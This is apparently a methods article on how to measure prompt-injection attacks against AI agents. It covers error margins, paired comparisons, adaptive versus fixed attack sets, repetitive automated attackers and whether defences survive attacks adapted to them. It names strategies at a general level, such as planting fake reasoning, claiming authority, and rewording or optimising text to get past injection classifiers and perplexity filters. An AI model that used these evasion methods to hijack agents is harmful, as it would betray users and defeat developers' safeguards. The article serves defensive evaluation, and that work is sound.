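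Neither method captures the uncertainty from a factor that all the groups share. If every scenario uses the same wording, resampling the scenarios gives a standard error of about 4.4 points instead of the full 14.8. Both methods also need a fair number of groups and are close to useless with two or three scenarios.

A grid groups results by both row and column, so the tester should resample both. Wu and Lim did this in their tests of TypeSafe AI's decision model Jev, resampling attacker goals and user requests separately. Under the simple formula, the 2.0% success rate of their plain request has a standard error of 0.3 points. But all the successes came from one of the 30 attacker goals, and treating the goals as the independent units raises the standard error to 2.0 points. About 36% of random draws of 30 goals with replacement would miss that goal and give a rate of zero.

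Multilevel models estimate all the sources of variation together. Typically, they treat the log-odds of a successful attack as the sum of an overall level, an effect for the scenario, an effect for the wording and an effect for the combination of the two. They assume that each kind of effect follows a bell curve and estimate the width of each curve. They suit a pilot well because the widths show how to allocate the testing budget, but the tester has to convert the widths from the log-odds scale before using the formula for V. The estimated effects can also reveal a scenario where attacks succeed so rarely that the check for success may be faulty.

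NIST applied such models to results from 22 language models on three ordinary benchmarks. This approach gave average scores similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions. The bell curve may be a poor assumption for attacks on agents, since some scenarios seem practically immune while in others the attack succeeds every time.

### Comparing two systems

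To find out whether a new version of an agent is safer, the tester should attack both versions with the same wordings in the same scenarios and compare them pair by pair. Suppose attacks succeed against the old version in 60 of 200 scenarios and against the new one in 44. Treated as separate samples, the 8-point difference has a 95% interval of about −1 to 17 points, so it could be chance. Now suppose the pairs look like this:

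| | New version hijacked | New version resists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version hijacked | 40 | 20 |
| Old version resists | 4 | 136 |

The 176 scenarios where both versions behaved alike don't show which is safer. The new version did better in 20 of the other 24. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time, by McNemar's test. The paired confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 13 percentage points.

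Pairing works because the same scenarios tend to be difficult for both versions, so differences in difficulty cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons can reveal differences several times smaller. Repeated runs also help more with pairing, because chance makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to about 7.5. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, even with no chance variation in the answers.

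Some recent papers on defending agents match the method to the data. *PACE* (2026) uses a Wilson interval for its adaptive attacks, resamples whole tasks when several attacks share one, and specifies McNemar's test for paired comparisons, with a correction for multiple comparisons. It also states that its main tables have no intervals and claims no significant differences from them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for single rates and the related Newcombe-Wilson interval for differences between rates. In its usual form, the Newcombe-Wilson interval is meant for two separate samples and doesn't use the pairing.

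McNemar's test still assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 20 scenarios in which the new version did better all contained the same injection task, they would show that the developer had fixed one weakness, so the tester should resample by injection task.

Pairing also can't remove interactions between system and wording. A wording that hardly works on one model may be the most effective one on another, as with the memory attacks, so a paired test with one wording compares two systems only on that wording.

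Agent software has a similar effect. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs in which 17 models, paired with six kinds of agent software, attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Under those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other were clearly separated. Once Messing also allowed for differences between tasks and between software, none of the pairs were clearly separated.

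### A benchmark that reports its intervals

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports more about uncertainty than most attack studies do. Its benchmark tests agents that turn past experiences into lasting memories. An attacker interferes with this process in one of five ways, for example by adding fabricated records or changing the order in which the agent processes genuine ones. The attack succeeds if the agent then recommends the action the attacker wanted. The agents don't carry out the actions, so the success rates are not hijacking rates in AgentDojo's sense.

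For Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions, the average attack success rate over the five types is 35.2%, with a 95% interval of 32.3% to 38.2%. Pan and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole cases 10,000 times, because one case can contain several questions. The interval reflects both differences between cases and randomness in the model's answers.

The interval for the average is probably too narrow. The 1,016 cases come from only 235 stories, most of which the benchmark uses for several types of attack. Cases based on the same story may be similarly easy or hard, but the interval is about as wide as it would be if results for the five types were unrelated. If they had a correlation of 0.3 within a story, the margin would be around 4 points instead of 3. Resampling by story would show whether the interval is too narrow and by how much.

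All the cases also share a template that contrasts a sensible policy with a tempting alternative. In the variance split, that template acts like a single wording, so resampling the cases can't show how much it affects the results. The software is also fixed. When Pan and colleagues switched to a second implementation of the same memory design, Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate for one type of attack fell from 84.3% to 76.8%, just below the original interval of 78.1% to 90.1%.

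The largest omission is the choice of which questions to count. The attack success rate includes only questions that the agent answers correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in its own words, 57.3% of the questions qualified on average. Its attack success rate was 65.0%, with an interval of 61.0% to 68.9%, but confirmed successes made up only 37.2% of all the questions. Pan and colleagues report both figures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks more vulnerable than Qwen3.8-Flash on the first (65.0% against 61.9%) but less vulnerable on the second (37.2% against 42.1%). A confidence interval can't show which model is more vulnerable overall, because the two figures estimate different things.

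### Average, percentile or worst case

The average rate over wordings applies to an attacker who picks one wording at random from a set like the tester's. Real attackers are likely to try several and keep the best, so testers may want to report the highest rate, but that rate depends on how many wordings they tried.

In the invented example, wordings have an average success rate of 30% and a standard deviation of 14 points. If their rates follow a bell curve, the best wording in the set will on average have the following true rate:

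| Wordings tried | Expected rate of the best one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 100 | 65% |

The agent is equally vulnerable in every row, but a developer who tests five wordings and reports a worst case of 46% will look safer than a competitor who tests a hundred and reports 65%. Messing uses the same calculation for leaderboards, where a developer can privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, submitting 27 variants scored by one judge using one set of instructions would raise the expected score by 56 points. Averaging over three judges and five sets of instructions reduced the increase to 32 points.

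Luck inflates the highest measured rate further, so the wording that produced it needs a second test on new scenarios. If the tester runs 20 wordings once in each of 10 scenarios, the highest measured rate will average about 65%, but that wording's true rate will average about 50%. With 50 scenarios, the averages are about 58% and 55%.

Trying more wordings makes the estimate of a high percentile more precise without pushing it upwards. In the example, the 90th percentile is 48%, which means one wording in ten does better than that. About 20 wordings are enough for a rough estimate of the 90th percentile, but the 99th percentile needs several hundred.

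Estimating percentiles is one of the few purposes that justify many repeats. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran 384 attacks 50 times each against a simulated chat application. With one run each, every attack would have scored either 0% or 100%. The repeats showed that a large group of attacks almost never worked and a smaller group worked fairly often, a difference not visible in the overall average. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, acted as the target and judged the results, so the exact distribution of success rates may not carry over to other models, let alone agents.

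For most purposes, a tester should report the average and a high percentile, each with an interval. The highest rate is also worth reporting if the tester states how many wordings were tried, because it shows that a wording this effective exists and gives a lower bound on the worst case.

### When no attack succeeds

A rate of zero also needs an error margin. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, for all but very small n,

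p ≈ 3/n.

For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, the upper bound on the true success rate is 2.3%. Zero successes would not be surprising at any true rate up to that bound. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit because it splits its 5% error between the two ends.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company with a commercial interest in how people value security tests, but the argument is mathematical and readers can check it. The examples concern harmful answers from chat models, but the formulas apply to any yes-or-no test.

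Suppose a system is either risky, with a success rate of p₁ per trial, or acceptable, with a lower rate of p₀. After n trials without a success, the odds that the system is risky have to be multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 items. With that many trials, and rates of 1% for a risky system and 0.5% for an acceptable one, Λ is 0.073. Someone who initially thought the system equally likely to be risky or acceptable should now put the chance that it is risky at about 7%. If both rates are ten times lower, Λ is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

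Kaur also calculates how many trials different claims require. A system with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials without a failure. It takes 458 trials without a failure to cut the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of ten. Both numbers are roughly inversely proportional to the rate, so for a rate of 0.01% (against 0.005% in the second case) they rise to 29,956 and 46,049.

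At some point the numbers become unaffordable. If a tester can run at most N trials and wants the odds to fall to a fraction τ of what they were, a clean result can't achieve this for rates below about

−ln τ / (N × (1 − r)),

where r is p₀/p₁. With 100,000 trials and r at a half, even halving the odds is impossible when the risky rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Runs of an agent cost more than single chatbot answers. A tester who can afford 1,000 independent runs and wants a tenfold change in the odds reaches the limit at a rate of about 0.46%. That would be a serious weakness in an assistant that reads hundreds of strangers' emails a week.

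Kaur disagrees with those who conclude from this that clean results are nearly worthless. If attacks succeed 1% of the time against a risky system and 0.5% of the time against an acceptable one, a clean result over 520 trials is stronger evidence of which system is being tested than a single success is. A single success would even favour the acceptable system, because a risky one should have produced about five. However, a reproducible success does show that the attack can work.

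### Attacks that tell safe systems from unsafe ones

The same formula works for any attack procedure if q₁ is its chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and q₀ its chance against a safe one. Kaur measures the evidence from one failed trial in bits:

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|.

Each bit of evidence that a system is safe halves the odds that it is unsafe. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack provides 3.17 bits and cuts the odds to a ninth of what they were. If the attack works on 90% of both, a failed attack provides no evidence either way.

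An attack can appear to succeed even against a safe agent, because the judge returns a false positive or because the agent sometimes does what the attacker wants even when there is no attack.

With attacks on agents, the more common problem is probably that q₁ is low. An old attack text that every developer has trained against may fail on nearly all models, including ones that new wording would easily hijack, in which case thousands of failed attempts provide little reassurance. Kaur recommends measuring q₁ on a positive control, meaning a system known to have the weakness. For agents, this could be an older model or one without its safeguards. Kaur adds that few laboratories publish such a rate.

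All these numbers assume that the trials are independent, and the variance split shows how wrong that assumption can be. Suppose one wording in five succeeds 5% of the time against an agent and the others never succeed. The average success rate is 1%, so 299 trials have a 5% chance of producing no successes if each uses a different wording chosen at random. With 20 wordings and 15 runs of each, the chance is about 10%. With a single wording for every trial, it is 80%, because four in five wordings never work.

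Kaur does discuss dependence. The proposed correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a correlation of 0.1, 520 trials count as about 153. If all the trials share one wording, the whole test is a single group. In the example, ρ is about 0.04, the correction reduces 299 trials to about 23, and 23 independent trials would come out clean 79% of the time, very close to the exact answer.

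The correction therefore works only if the tester knows ρ. A test in which every attack fails can't be used to estimate ρ, because the results are all zeros whether or not the wordings differ in effectiveness. The tester has to estimate ρ on a system where some of the attacks succeed, which is another use for a positive control.

In Wu and Lim's experiment on Jev, an order to disregard instructions never succeeded in 2,550 calls, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.12% on its success rate. A plain request with the same goals in the same cases had a success rate 17 times that bound.

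## Fixed attack sets and attackers that adapt

An error margin describes how an agent would do against more attacks of the kind the tester used, but a real attacker can try other kinds. If the first email fails, the attacker may be able to see what the agent did and write a different one. A test with a fixed set of attacks only measures resistance to texts that somebody wrote before seeing how the agent responds.

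### How the two kinds of test work

A static benchmark replays stored attack texts. AgentDojo, for example, comes with a few templates. The tester picks one and the software inserts the attacker's task into it, so the wording around the task is the same in every scenario.

In an adaptive test, an attacker, usually another language model, writes a text. The test software plants the text, runs the agent and uses the judge to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. If the attack failed, the attacker gets information about what happened, such as the agent's tool calls or a critic's explanation of the failure, and writes a new version. The software resets the environment before each attempt, so the agent has no memory of earlier ones. This repeats until an attack succeeds or the attempt limit is reached.

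Adaptive tests can measure two different things. Some testers search for a new attack text for every scenario and report the share of scenarios in which they found one that worked. This is an ASR at k in which the text changes between attempts, and it represents an attacker who can rehearse against the exact situation. Other testers develop a single text on practice scenarios, freeze it, and report how often it works on scenarios not used to develop it. This is closer to an attacker who prepares one email and sends it to many strangers.

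### From 11% to 81%

In January 2025, CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against attackers who adapt. This version resisted known attacks much better than the one before it. Red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

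Testing on held-out tasks means that luck in picking the best text can explain at most a small part of the 70-point rise.

The team held out user tasks but not attacker tasks, so the new attack text might have worked only for the attacker's goals in Workspace. But the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, where the attacker has different goals. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without knowing much about the particular environment.

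AgentDojo allows one attempt per scenario, so the increase came from better text rather than extra attempts. In most later adaptive tests, the two effects are harder to separate.

### Seven models and 64 attempts

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read web pages. Most of the attack texts in its benchmark come from live websites, where Perplexity's browser agent had encountered them. The first attempt on each of 1,024 tasks used the original text. If it failed, other language models revised the text based on a critic's analysis of the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. They could change the attack's wording, formatting and position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

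The table splits the adapted result by the attacker's goal. Some attacks only had to change what the agent told the user, while others had to change something in the application, such as a file or a message.

| Model | Original text | Adapted, change the answer | Adapted, change the application | Adapted, all goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
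| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

The original attack texts would have been a poor guide for choosing a model. They worked on Kimi K2 in 6 tasks and on Claude Sonnet 5 in 21, so a static test would have made Kimi K2 look safer. After the attacks were adapted, Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable of the seven models and Claude Sonnet 5 was the least vulnerable.

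The jump is large partly because the original texts were weak. Whoever put them on those websites probably had no particular agent or user task in mind, and in about a quarter of the benchmark the attack isn't in the language of the page. A static set with better texts would have started with a higher attack success rate.

The search broke all seven models in 284 tasks. If the models' weaknesses had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about 127. The search broke Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model, in 314 tasks, and in nine out of ten of those it also broke every other model, though not necessarily with the same text. Some tasks are easy to attack. One likely reason is the attacker's goal, since roughly seven tasks in ten needed only a changed answer.

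### Revising or merely trying again

The original text had one attempt and the adaptive search had up to 64, so the difference between their results combines the effects of revising and retrying.

Repetition helps most when every scenario is equally difficult, so the published rates set an upper limit on what retrying alone could have achieved. If the original texts had a 0.59% chance of success in every task on Kimi K2, repeating them 64 times would have succeeded in 31% of tasks, while the search succeeded in 95%. The limit for Claude Haiku 4.5 is also 31%, and the search achieved 79%. For GPT-5.5, the limit is 27% and the search achieved 65%. These limits are based on five or six successes each, but even the upper ends of the 95% Wilson intervals raise them only to between 52% and 56%. Revising the texts must therefore account for much of the search's success on these models.

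For Claude Sonnet 5, the ceiling of 73% is well above the measured 31%, so the same calculation doesn't show whether revising helped. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the ceiling at 64 attempts is about as high as the measured rate. But Chen and colleagues also report a rate of 78.9% for this model after eight attempts, and repeating the original texts eight times could have reached at most 28%.

Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, report a similar gap that is harder to interpret. In 21 scenarios, an attacking model had 15 rounds and could see the defending model's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15. An attack with a 1% chance per round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds 14% of the time, so retrying could explain a good part of the increase if the true first-round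 rate was near 1%, but almost none of it if that rate was near zero.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from attacks on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in AgentDojo. In the runs with the paper's own attacker, Qwen always chose the highest-scoring token, so sending the same text again would usually have produced the same result. AgentDojo's template succeeded in 10.4% of the scenarios. Rewriting it up to 600 times per scenario raised that to 68.2%, and hardly any of the increase can come from chance in Qwen's answers.

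Yet the most successful attacker in their comparison, CtH, wrote all its texts for a scenario in advance. CtH is a small model that other researchers had trained to write prompt injections by practising on different target models. Damianakis and Psounis class it as an adaptive attacker, but it didn't adjust its texts to how Qwen behaved. Its first text worked in 42.6% of scenarios, and at least one of its 41 texts worked in 84.1%. With that many attempts, it beat a less skilled attacker that used feedback.

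A tester could separate the effects of variety and feedback by giving three attackers the same number of runs. The first repeats the original text, the second uses different texts written in advance, and the third revises its text after each failure. The difference in success between the first two shows how much variety helps, and the difference between the last two shows how much feedback helps. The same model should write the texts for the second and third attackers.

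### Human attackers

People adapted more freely in the competition that Gray Swan hosted. After seeing how an agent responded, they could revise the attack, switch to another scenario, or reuse an attack that had worked on one model against the next. One template, with minimal changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Planting fake reasoning for the agent to continue had the highest success rate overall, and it was among the most effective strategies against Claude, GPT and open models alike.

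Success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the 31% to 95% in the web-page test, because the competition divided successes by attempts, while Chen and colleagues divided broken tasks by all tasks.

The Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite results give both rates for the same runs. The search broke 958 of the 1,024 tasks, or 93.55%. It used an average of 9.73 attempts per task, counting all 64 attempts on each task it never broke. That is about 9,960 attempts, of which 9.6% succeeded. By the competition's method of counting, the agent's rate would therefore be only slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

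Even after this conversion, the two tests aren't comparable. The automated search stopped as soon as it broke a task, but competitors could keep scoring in a scenario they had already broken. They also chose which scenarios to attack, so a per-attempt rate can rise because many people chose an easy one.

### How much depends on the attacker

Damianakis and Psounis tested several automated attackers against Qwen3.6-35B, giving each roughly the same amount of computing power, including any used for training beforehand. The table shows in how many of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios each attacker succeeded. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the test. The two unnamed middle rows are versions of the researchers' own attacker. One tries a long list of techniques, and the other keeps rewriting AgentDojo's template.

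| Attacker | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo's template, unchanged | 1 | 10.4% |
| Many techniques | 529 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% |
| Rewriting the template | 601 | 68.2% |
| CtH | 41 | 84.1% |

An adaptive test of this one model could therefore have produced a rate anywhere from 43% to 84%. The number of attempts is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because a single PIMiner attempt used about 24 times as much computing power as an attempt by the paper's own attacker. Raising the number of attempts to 100 per scenario increased PIMiner's rate to 65.4% and CtH's to 87.4%.

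The starting text also matters. With 529 attempts each on AgentDojo, rewriting the template broke 67.0% of scenarios, while trying many techniques broke 42.9%. On the 41 scenarios that Gray Swan released after its competition, where the unchanged template never worked, rewriting broke 12 and trying many techniques broke 14. Rewriting's advantage on AgentDojo probably came from a good starting text.

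An attacker may also have practised on the test scenarios. PIMiner had built one of its libraries on 20 of those 41 scenarios. It succeeded on 16 of the 41, and the many-techniques attacker succeeded on 14. On the 21 scenarios PIMiner hadn't practised on, it succeeded on 9 and the many-techniques attacker on 10. These numbers are too small to rank the attackers, but they show why testers should keep some scenarios hidden from automated attackers, as CAISI did with human attackers.

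Changing the attack method can change which model looks safer. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on the same 81 pairs of user task and attacker's goal. With an established search method called TAP, Gemma-4-31B looked far safer than GPT-4.1 (attacks succeeded on 8.6% of pairs, compared with 66.7%). With a new method that spreads the attacker's instruction over a long text, Gemma-4-31B was more vulnerable than GPT-4.1 (91.4% compared with 58.0%). The new method wasn't always more effective than TAP. On Ministral-3-14B, it succeeded on 61.7% of pairs, while TAP succeeded on 84.0%.

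An adaptive search gives different results when it is repeated, because chance affects the attacker's proposals, its choice of which failed text to revise, and the agent's answers. Lee and colleagues ran two methods with three different seeds on four models, using the same 81 pairs each time. The standard deviations of the success rates ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest was for an older method on Muse-Glimmer-30B, where the average success rate was 30.0%. The paper's main comparison gives 23.5% for the same method and model. These figures fit three searches that broke 19, 26 and 28 pairs, in which case the best search would have scored 11 points higher than the worst.

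Lee and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't undermine their main conclusion, because on these four models the new method beat the old one by 23 points or more. But it would matter a great deal to a buyer comparing two agents at 24% and 30%. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Since the pairs never changed, the figures also leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

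With a separate search for every pair, good and bad luck partly cancel out in the total. If a team instead develops a single text for all scenarios, the luck of that one search affects every scenario, so adding scenarios doesn't average it out, just as it doesn't with a single fixed wording. The tester has to repeat the whole search, preferably with other people or another attacking model.

Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Pooling the results of three attacking models gave Jain and colleagues up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best of the three found alone. Defending models also differ in where they are weak. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates (8.3% and 11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Opus 4.6 and 7% on GPT-5.4. The intervals for those two rates (36% to 80% and 1% to 30%) don't overlap,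 but the most striking gap among 21 scenarios will be partly due to chance.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A successful search proves that a working attack exists, but a search can also miss working attacks because the attacker's method or budget is limited. An adaptive attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of scenarios that a better attacker with the same access could break.

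The bound can be far too low. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker, given 150 attempts, in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but it spent its attempts on other things.

Results on strong models are especially hard to interpret for this reason. Damianakis and Psounis also ran their attackers on Claude Haiku 5.5, in 97 scenarios. AgentDojo's unchanged template succeeded in four, and the adaptive attackers that ran on all 97 succeeded in five or six each. The model may be that robust, or a stronger attacker might have succeeded more often. The attackers relied on open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and their success against Qwen3.6-35B only shows that they can hijack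 a much weaker model.

A search can overstate vulnerability only when the judge wrongly reports that an attack succeeded. A search that continues until the judge reports success selects for any text the judge accepts, including texts it accepts by mistake. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o judged whether each attack had worked, and each search could run the agent up to 129 times, which left many chances for a false positive.

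Dziemian and colleagues call the competition's results an upper bound because participants had more information than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. An adaptive test can overstate what an ordinary outsider could do without that access and still understate what the best attacker could do with it. The average success rate over attempts isn't a bound on either, however, since a more skilled group of participants would have had a higher one. For most models, the number of successes was still growing in proportion to the number of attempts when the competition ended, so participants weren't running out of attacks.

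### What fixed sets are good for

Static tests need relatively few runs of the target agent. Trying AgentDojo's template once in every scenario takes about 950 runs, while the many-techniques attacker used 305,400 to cover the same scenarios, more than 300 times as many.

Fixed attack sets are also repeatable, which makes them better than adaptive searches for catching regressions. A developer who edits an agent's instructions can replay the same attacks, see which ones have started to work, and compare the two versions attack by attack. An adaptive search would write different texts for each version and might happen to find stronger attacks for one of them, so a difference in results might not come from the edit.

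Successful attacks from an adaptive test can become a new fixed set. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 of them, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them on the 13 competition models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 again had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, and the other Claude and GPT models also did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, had a rate of 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%).

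The results of such a replay depend on which models the attacks originally broke. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally broken Opus 4.5, and those worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. If most of the set comes from attacks on weak models, a strong model will almost automatically get a low attack success rate.

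The selection also puts the models that took part in the original competition at a disadvantage. At least half of the 44 attacks worked on Opus 4.5 again, accounting for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against it in the replay. A model that wasn't in the competition faces no attacks that people developed against it, so it will tend to look better than if it had taken part.

Fixed attack sets also become outdated. Chen and colleagues dated the attacks they had found on live websites and classified them by type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of the three by the end of 2025 and another 133 by late September 2026. Developers may also have trained their models on the published attack texts.

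### Many copies of the same attack

A large attack set can still lack variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

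The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The copy trained on the larger collection was also more vulnerable in three of the four set-ups they tried.

Their explanation is that an automated attacker keeps using a trick once it finds one that works. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer had passed its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks learns to resist those tricks but remains vulnerable to others.

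This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the difference between 19 and 11 out of 40 is 20 points, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 41. Simple attacks had already broken the untrained model on all 40 tasks, so the rates don't describe ordinary tasks. The two collections also came from different tools and may differ in more than repetition. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped adding much new material early on, so it isn't clear that the larger one was more repetitive.

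Damianakis and Psounis found the same tendency with a different method. They had a language model label successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B using a list of 34 techniques. Over 99% of CtH's successes included a claim of authority. The three attackers from other researchers each covered at most 22 techniques, with up to 788 successes each, while a low-budget version of Damianakis and Psounis's own attacker covered 26 with 230. Their attacker works through the same list of techniques, which gives it an advantage on this measure. In equal samples of 98 successes, the lead was much smaller, with 22.9 techniques for the full version of their attacker and 20.4 for the best of the others.

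Duplicates reduce the effective sample size, the number of independent attacks that would give equally precise results. Kaur's correction for grouped trials gives the size of this reduction. Suppose the 7,132 attacks were variations on ten tricks, about 713 of each. If success on a new model had a correlation of only 0.1 between variations on the same trick, the effective sample size would be about 99. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be 11. A tester would learn little about an eleventh trick, however many rewordings the tool added.

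Duplicates also change what the average measures. In a set of 1,000 attacks that all work on some agent, 700 might be versions of one trick and the other 300 spread over 30 other tricks. If the developer blocks the common trick, the attack success rate falls from 100% to 30%, though 30 of the 31 tricks still work. If each trick had equal weight, the rate would fall only to 97%.

Removing exact copies isn't enough to prevent this. The competition's organisers removed them for each model and scenario, and Dziemian and colleagues still found 63 nearly identical attacks built on the template that worked in 21 scenarios. A tester should group attacks by technique, report the number of groups alongside the number of attacks, and resample whole groups when calculating an interval.

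Small collections need the same check. One of the automated attackers that Damianakis and Psounis ran against Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 4 of 57 scenarios. All four successes used the same text, which was the attacker's task with nothing added.

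## Whether reported defences hold up

Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed set of attacks against an agent that uses it, then publish the lower attack success rate, which is sometimes zero. But the attacks were usually written before the defence existed, so a low rate may only mean that nobody has yet written attacks that target the defence.

### What each kind of defence relies on

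The simplest defences are instructions. A developer can warn the model not to obey outside text, repeat the user's request after every tool result (sandwiching), or mark outside text as such (spotlighting). The model still processes the attack, and the defence is just one more piece of text influencing its response, so a more persuasively worded attack can succeed despite it.

Other defences train the model on examples of attacks and the correct responses. The model may learn that tool outputs have no authority, in which case new wordings shouldn't matter. But new wordings will still matter if it learns only to recognise phrases like those in the examples. Either way, the model will do well on attacks that resemble its training examples, so the developer can't use a low hijacking rate on those attacks to determine which it has learned.

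Filters try to catch attacks before the agent acts on them. Most are small classifiers trained on attacks and harmless text, so they rely only on wording. A filter makes the attacker's job harder, because the text now has to look harmless and still hijack the agent. A few defences check behaviour instead. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. This depends less on wording, though the attacker's text can influence the second run too.

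Finally, some system designs limit what outside text can cause. If an agent chooses all its tool calls before it opens an email, no wording in that email can make it add another. Wording should make no difference to anything such a design covers, but the design may not cover everything.

### Eight defences on two small agents

Simple defences can fail even against fixed attack texts. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran four styles of attack on nine open models in AgentDojo's Banking environment. Without a defence, attackers hijacked the models in 82% to 100% of runs. Six defences, including warnings, sandwiching, spotlighting and a keyword filter, made little difference. The rate on Qwen3-14B, the most resistant model, was about one percentage point higher with sandwiching, but this difference of about six runs out of 576 could be chance.

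When a defence lowers the hijacking rate for fixed attack texts, the next step is to test it against attacks adapted to it. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) did this for eight defences based on instructions, training, filters and paraphrasing of the outside text. One agent was Vicuna-7B, a chat model told how to use tools in its prompt, and the other was Llama 3 8B, which its developer had trained to call tools. The paper tested only six of the defences on Llama, because its input format already separates tool results from the rest. The 100 test cases came from the InjecAgent benchmark. Half aimed at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half at stealing data.

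Without a defence, the original attack texts succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most defences lowered these rates, and additional training on failed attacks reduced Vicuna's rate to 12%. After Zhan and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 50% for every defence on both agents.

The change is clearest for the filters. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injections flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama. Another filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, which catches the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. With this filter in place on Vicuna, gibberish optimised against an undefended agent succeeded 24% of the time, and text optimised against the agent and filter together succeeded 76% of the time. A developer who tested the filter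 with a strong but generic automated attack would have measured only the 24% success rate.

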